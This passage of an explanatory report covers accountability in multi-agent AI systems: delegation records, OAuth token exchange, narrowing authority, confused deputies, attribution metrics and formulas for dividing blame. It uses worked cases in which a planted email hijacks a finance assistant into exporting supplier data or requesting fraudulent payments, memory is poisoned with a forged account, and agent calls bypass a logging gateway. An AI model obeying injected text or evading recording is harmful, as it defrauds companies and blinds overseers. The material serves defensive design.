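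The delegation fields did not make searches noticeably faster, but they give analysts shorter queries to write and maintain. Mishra and Sharad counted the query steps needed to find sensitive data that had left the company. It took two or three steps with delegation records and 8 to 14 with ordinary records, which required steps such as matching user names between systems and guessing which events belong together. They didn't time analysts doing real investigations, so it isn't clear how many hours a company would save.

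### Calls that bypass the gateway

To find calls that bypassed the gateway, Mishra and Sharad suggest comparing its records with a list of the tools the agent is supposed to use. If a listed tool has no events during a delegation, an investigator can ask whether the agent reached it some other way. But the task may not have needed that tool. The comparison can also miss a bypass. If the agent sends most of its emails through the gateway and one around it, the records will still show events for the email tool, with no obvious gap.

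A missing record is better evidence that the agent made no call if the company blocks every route that avoids recording. The company could run a separate program that intercepts the agent's network traffic and use network rules to block any traffic that bypasses it. Code that records calls from inside the agent's own program is easier to install but also easier to bypass.

How far a company can enforce such a rule depends on who runs the agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems shared by several organisations under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A company can require a gateway on its own authority only in the first kind. In the other two, its payments agent might keep excellent delegation records while a supplier's agent keeps none.

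A dishonest employee could also stay inside the gateway and split a job into many small delegations. Mishra and Sharad describe someone who uses ten delegations to read ten sensitive documents and an eleventh to send them out. No single delegation looks especially serious, but a search for the employee's name would return all eleven, and an unusual number of short delegations might itself be a warning.

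### Authority used and authority intended

A correct delegation record identifies the authority that an agent used, but it doesn't show that the principal wanted the action. In the finance assistant's compromised run, calls 6 and 7 would correctly appear under the request to summarise emails and pay invoice 1042, because the assistant used the access it had received for that request. But the user never wanted the supplier list to leave the company, and the record alone isn't grounds for blaming them. An investigator still has to examine what the assistant read to find out whether the planted email caused the calls.

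Even without an attack, it may be unclear what a request allowed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that an instruction such as "summarize and send the report" states a goal without specifying the permitted operations, recipients or time limit. The agent has to work these out. An investigator can use the delegation identifier to find the original request, but someone may still have to decide what it meant.

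The finance manager's request to correct the suppliers' bank details plainly allows the assistant to change an account number, but not necessarily on the basis of an email. If the request had allowed changes only after a phone call to the supplier, an investigator could check for the call. Without that condition, the delegation record could show that the change was part of the bank-details job, but the manager and the company could still disagree about whether the assistant had permission to make it.

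## How can responsibility be followed down a chain of agents?

One company's delegation record isn't passed on when a payment enters another company's systems. In the finance assistant's clean run, the finance manager asks the assistant to pay invoice 1042. The assistant hands the payment to the payments agent, which calls the bank's payment service, and the bank moves €4,650. If the supplier later says the money never arrived, the bank will search its own log. The credential that the payments agent presented determines what the bank finds there.

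### Three designs for the bank's log

Assume that the manager has the right to make payments. The company could give the payments agent access to the bank in three ways.

| Design | Name in the bank's log | What the log suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared service account | company-agents | One of the company's programs made the payment |
| Agent impersonates the user | finance-manager | The manager made the payment in person |
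| Token names the user and the agent | payments-agent, for finance-manager | The payments agent made the payment on the manager's behalf |

Agents that share an account use the same secret key. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that the service can't distinguish the intended agent from a compromised program with that key. The company might work out which agent paid by matching times and amounts in its gateway's records, but the bank doesn't have those records. The paper calls the missing link between a call and a human request the "attribution gap". It considers a call with this gap more dangerous than one without a valid login, because the call passes every formal check.

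When the payments agent impersonates the manager, the bank has a person's name in its log, but the log is misleading because the manager may have been asleep when the agent ran. If the agent starts to misbehave, the bank can't block it without blocking the manager too.

The token that names both avoids these problems, provided that the bank's software reads and stores both names.

### How a token can name several agents

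OAuth is a web standard that lets a program act for a user without knowing the user's password. The program presents a token, a credential that an authorization server has issued. An extension called OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2020 as RFC 8693, lets a program swap one token for another. For invoice 1042, the exchange could work like this:

1. The finance assistant calls the payments agent with a token that names the manager as the user and the assistant as the actor, the program acting for the user.
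2. The payments agent sends this token to the company's authorization server, along with a token that identifies the payments agent itself. It asks for a new token that the bank will accept.
3. The server checks whether the company's rules allow the payments agent to act for the manager. If they do, it issues the new token.
4. The payments agent presents the new token to the bank.

With invented names, and without fields such as the expiry time, the new token could contain this:

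```
{
  "sub": "finance-manager",
  "aud": "bank-payments",
  "scope": "payments",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payments-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "finance-assistant" }
  }
}
```

The first "sub" is the user, and "aud" is the service that should accept the token. The outer "act" claim identifies the current actor, and the one nested inside it identifies the previous actor. A longer chain would have more layers, with the earliest actor in the innermost one.

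Under the standard, the bank may consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor when it decides whether to allow the payment. Earlier actors are listed only for information. The bank can record that the finance assistant was involved, but it must not approve or refuse the payment for that reason. If the company doesn't want this assistant to start payments, its own authorization server has to refuse the exchange in step 3.

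The nested claim also has limits as evidence. The authorization server writes it, and the finance assistant does not sign it. It doesn't show what the manager asked for, or whether the assistant passed the request on correctly. If the manager had given the assistant two jobs, the tokens for both could look the same. The list can also be incomplete, because a program may use its own credential instead of exchanging the one it received. Token Exchange also supports impersonation, so a company can adopt the standard and still leave the agent's name out of the bank's log.

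Some newer designs collect evidence from every party in the chain. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes the Agent Identity Protocol, in which each party that handles the work adds a signed entry. The finished chain of entries both authorizes the action and records how that permission was passed along. But every party has to take part, which is hard to ensure when the agents run on different systems.

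### Narrowing authority at each hop

The scope in the example token is only "payments". If the bank checked nothing else, the payments agent could use the token to pay any invoice on the manager's behalf.

In a safer design, each agent passes on only the part of its authority that the next one needs. Security researchers call this attenuation. If *G*₀ is the set of actions open to the manager, *G*₁ the set open to the assistant on the manager's behalf and *G*₂ the set open to the payments agent, then *G*₀ ⊇ *G*₁ ⊇ *G*₂. The table shows how this could work for invoice 1042, again with invented limits.

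| Party | Authority for this task |
| --- | --- |
| Finance manager | Read all supplier records and make supplier payments of up to €50,000 |
| Finance assistant | Read this week's supplier emails, the invoices and the purchase orders, and request payment of invoice 1042 |
| Payments agent | Make one payment for invoice 1042 today, of up to €4,650, to the account on file, without delegating further |

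With these limits, a hijacked payments agent could do little harm. The assistant couldn't export the supplier list in call 6 either, because the task doesn't include that permission.

Ordinary OAuth scopes are too coarse for such limits. A scope such as "email.send" doesn't specify the recipient or the task. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a program describe a particular transaction in structured fields. Macaroons, a kind of token, let whoever holds one add restrictions but not remove them. The finance assistant could take a macaroon for supplier payments, add a limit of one payment to one account and pass it on. The limit holds only if the service that receives the macaroon understands and enforces it.

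A limit is also only as reliable as its source. The manager never mentioned €4,650, so the assistant has to take the figure from the invoice. If an attacker had changed the invoice to €9,300, the assistant might set the limit at €9,300. The limit on which account can be paid is more useful here, because the company already has the supplier's details on file.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, suggest a further restriction on which permissions an agent may hand to others. When an agent is competent to use a permission but not to judge which other agents should have it, they suggest that an outside verifier should approve the transfer.

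### The confused deputy

When nobody narrows the authority, an agent can use its own permissions for somebody who has no right to them. This is called the confused-deputy problem. The "deputy" is a program with authority from more than one source, and it is "confused" because it can't determine which authority should apply to a request.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes how the origin of a request could be lost in a chain of agents. A user lets an agent summarise invoices from an inbox, which requires only permission to read. One message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without passing on the read-only limit. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. The payment service receives the caller's identity, but no information that the request began with a stranger's email.

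The payments agent is vulnerable to the same attack if it relies on the finance director's standing permission to pay approved invoices below €5,000. Suppose a planted email leads the finance assistant to request €4,900 for an invented invoice and describe it as approved. If the payments agent accepts the approval without checking it, it pays the thief on the director's authority. The bank's log correctly records the director and the payments agent, although the director never heard of the invoice.

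The confused deputy is an old problem in computer security, but language models make it harder to prevent. An ordinary program follows fixed steps, whereas a planted email can change what an agent does. Authority is also spread over several people, agents and services, so there may be no single component with enough information to notice when it is misused.

One remedy is to remove the payments agent's general authority and let it use only the permission that comes with each request. If the assistant can pass on only a permission to pay invoice 1042, a request to pay another invoice will fail, however persuasive the email was. This approach, called object-capability security, removes the ambiguity that confuses the deputy. But *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* reviewed 89 sources and found no framework that applies it throughout a chain, from the user to the final tool.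 The approach also wouldn't stop a payment for invoice 1042 from going to the wrong account unless the permission specified the account.

Companies sometimes need an agent to have more authority than the person making the request. *SARC* lists "authority intersection" among its safeguards against authority growing as work passes between agents. Under a strict version, an agent could do only what everyone in the chain is allowed to do. In many companies, the user who asks for a payment has no right to move money, so this rule would block every payment they request. Such a company could instead keep the director's grant and have the payments agent check the approval in the accounting system, where the assistant can't change it.

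### Measuring how much of a chain survives

*Auditable Agents* proposes two measures of how well records preserve a chain. For each relevant action *s*, let ρ(*s*) be its true responsibility chain, from whoever carried out the action to the person who first asked for it. Let ρ̂(*s*) be the longest unbroken part of that chain that an auditor can recover, starting from whoever carried out the action.

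- Attribution completeness is the share of actions for which the auditor recovers the whole chain.
- Attribution chain depth is the average length of ρ̂(*s*).

The table shows the measures applied to the last four calls of the finance assistant's compromised run, assuming that the payments agent's software has lost the link to the hand-over.

| Call | True chain | Recovered length | Complete? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
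| 6. Export the supplier list | Finance assistant, manager | 2 of 2 | Yes |
| 7. Email the file out | Finance assistant, manager | 2 of 2 | Yes |
| 8. Hand over the payment | Finance assistant, manager | 2 of 2 | Yes |
| 9. Pay the supplier | Payments agent, finance assistant, manager | 1 of 3 | No |

Attribution completeness is 3/4, or 75%. Chain depth is (2 + 2 + 2 + 1)/4 = 1.75; it would be 2.25 if nothing had been lost. The comparison matters because chain depth depends on how long the true chains are. A depth of 2 would be perfect if every request went through a single agent, but in this run it would mean that part of a chain was missing.

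Neither average shows that the incomplete chain belongs to the only call that moved money. A company could calculate the measures separately for payments or give serious actions more weight.

The measures also heavily penalise a gap near the start of the chain. Suppose an auditor has only the bank's log for call 9. If the token names the payments agent and the manager but not the finance assistant, the recovered length is 1, because the chain breaks after the payments agent. With impersonation, the recovered length is 0, although the log names the manager. Only the token with the nested claim scores 3. For an auditor who only needs to identify the responsible person, the first log would be far more useful than its score of 1 implies.

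To calculate either measure, a company needs to know the true chains of delegation. It can know them in a test, where it sends requests through the system itself and checks what the records preserve. In an actual incident, investigators are still trying to find the true chain.

High-quality records can still leave out part of a chain of delegation. *Auditable Agents* reports on Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and signs the record. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and its signatures make later tampering detectable. But its records identify only the session and the agent that made the call, not all the agents that passed the work along. Aegis's developers wrote the paper, so they had no obvious reason to understate what it can do. They list recording full chains as an unsolved problem, because agent frameworks don't share a format for events.

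### Where chains break

In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, and Strata, which sells identity software, only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cites this figure without a sample size and suggests that, if the sample is representative, about three-quarters of deployments lack this form of accountability. That goes too far, because an organisation that can trace agents' actions in nine of its ten environments would still fall outside the 28%.

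The simplest way for the chain of responsibility to break is for an identifier to be lost. An agent may summarise the user's request before passing it on and leave out who made it. The next agent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies only its own software. Identifiers also disappear when somebody copies an agent's output into an email or a support ticket. If an employee sets up an agent without registering it, the company may see only a generic key and have no record of who owns the agent.

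Merging several agents' work can also hide where an error came from. Suppose one agent summarises the supplier's emails, another checks the purchase order and a third combines their notes into a recommendation to pay. If the first agent makes an error in its summary, the log may still list only the third agent as the source of the recommendation.

*Auditable Agents* reports on implicit execution tracing, a method that could help with merged text. It slightly alters how each agent chooses its words, in a pattern that depends on a secret key. An auditor with the keys can then estimate which agent wrote each part. In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of the text's tokens to the right agent. In a harder test that removed every agent identifier, it attributed only 22% to 24% correctly. Guessing among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, but the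 other methods scored at most 4.2%, so this measure may be stricter than the comparison with guessing implies. The method also requires the company to control how every agent generates its text, and it can't show who authorised an action such as a payment.

Shared memory can separate an action from its cause by days. Suppose the finance assistant reads a forged email on Monday and saves the supplier's "new" bank account in a memory that all its users share. On Friday, another manager asks it to pay the same supplier, and it uses the saved account. The records of Friday's payment contain a complete chain from the payments agent to the second manager, but neither of them introduced the false number. *Auditable Agents* notes that information from one user can affect another's work in this way even when there is no attacker. If the memory stored the source of each entry, an investigator could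 trace the account number to Monday's email.

A chain that spans different companies raises problems that better logging alone can't solve. The bank may trust the finance assistant's company without knowing its employees. The two companies have to agree on who may vouch for an agent, how one company's permissions translate into the other's and how quickly the bank learns that the assistant's company has withdrawn a permission. They also have to decide how much of the chain to disclose, since the bank may have no right to know who works on which invoice.

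Tomašev and colleagues describe a way to keep some of this private. If agent A hires agent B, and B passes part of the work to C, B checks C's work and sends A a signed report. A then doesn't need to monitor C directly. But the signature proves only that B made the report, not that the report is true, so A needs a reason to trust B's checks, such as certification by a third party.

Some outcomes result from more than one chain of delegation. Suppose one agent changes a supplier's bank details because of a forged email, and the payments agent later pays an invoice to the new account. The money would have reached the supplier if either agent had acted differently. Tracing the payment back leads to the payments agent, the finance assistant and the manager, but not to the agent that changed the bank details.

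For such cases, *Auditable Agents* replaces the chain with a graph that links two components if the output of one influenced an action of the other. Complete attribution then means recovering the relevant part of the graph. The graph describes what happened better than a chain does, but influence is harder to record than delegation. The finance assistant's actions depend on everything it reads, so a graph of every possible influence would have too many links to be useful. Investigators would need tests like those in MELON or ActGuard to decide which links mattered.

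### From the chain to blame

A complete chain shows who passed work to whom, but it doesn't settle who is to blame. For example, an attacker's doctored invoice might lead to a wrong payment. The manager, the assistant and the payments agent all belong in the chain, but the attacker is at fault, and perhaps so is whoever was supposed to protect the tool that fetched the invoice.

*Auditable Agents* treats the responsibility chain and the judgement about whether somebody broke a rule as separate parts of an audit. Even if the chain is complete, an auditor may be unable to make that judgement. For example, a company may require a phone call to the supplier before it pays a new account. If its records have no field for such calls, an auditor can't tell from them whether the company followed the rule.

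Sun (2026), in *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*, proposes a formula for dividing responsibility along a chain. Each hop has a delegation degree α between 0 and 1, the share of decision-making authority that the next agent receives. With α = 0, the agent only makes a recommendation, and with α = 1 it acts alone. In a chain of *k* agents, the accountability weight of agent *j* is:

*w*ⱼ = α₁ × α₂ × … × αⱼ × (1 − αⱼ₊₁)

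The last agent's weight is the product of all the degrees, because it passes nothing on.

Suppose the manager delegates to the finance assistant with degree 0.9, and the assistant delegates to the payments agent with degree 0.5. The assistant's weight is 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.45, and the payments agent's is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Sun states that the weights always sum to 1, but these two sum to 0.9.

The mistake is in the proof. Each agent's weight is the authority it received minus the authority it passed on, so the intermediate terms cancel and the weights add up to α₁, the share the first agent received. The missing 0.1 is the share the manager kept. The published formula therefore gives no responsibility to the person or agent that started the chain. Adding a weight of 1 − α₁ for this originator corrects the formula by making the total 1.

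Even the corrected formula depends on delegation degrees that nobody has measured. A delegation policy sets these degrees to balance safety against efficiency, so they describe how the system was supposed to divide control, which may differ from how it did. A party that can set its own degrees can also shift blame onto others. If the assistant had delegated with degree 0.9 instead of 0.5, its own weight would have fallen from 0.45 to 0.09 and the payments agent's would have risen to 0.81.

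The weights also cover only the chain, so a thief who planted an email or an engineer who left a tool unprotected would have a weight of zero. Sun reports no experiments yet. One planned test would check a bound on the weights in 10,000 random chains, which could reveal errors in the algebra but wouldn't show whether the weights match people's idea of fair blame.

Tomašev and colleagues propose settling liability in advance through "liability firebreaks", points that the parties agree on in a contract. At each one, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human for renewed authority. An agent has no money of its own, so in practice the company that runs it would have to accept the liability.

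The two approaches give different results if invoice 1042 goes to a thief. With the corrected weights, the manager would bear €465 of the €4,650 loss and each agent's operator would bear €2,092.50. With a firebreak at the payments agent, its operator would owe the whole amount if it had accepted liability. If it had not, the payment would have waited for the manager's answer. The firebreak doesn't require anyone to estimate shares of control, but it can place the full cost on a party that did little wrong.

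Tomašev and colleagues want stricter firebreaks for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and emails to outsiders. A firebreak before call 7 could have made the finance assistant stop and show the manager the outside address. But frequent stops would encourage the careless approvals seen in Anthropic's experiment.

A firebreak can also create what Tomašev and colleagues, using a term from earlier research, call a "moral crumple zone", in which a person has no real control and is there mainly to absorb liability. If the payments agent asks the manager only "Approve payment of invoice 1042?", the manager may become responsible for a change of bank account that was not included in the question.
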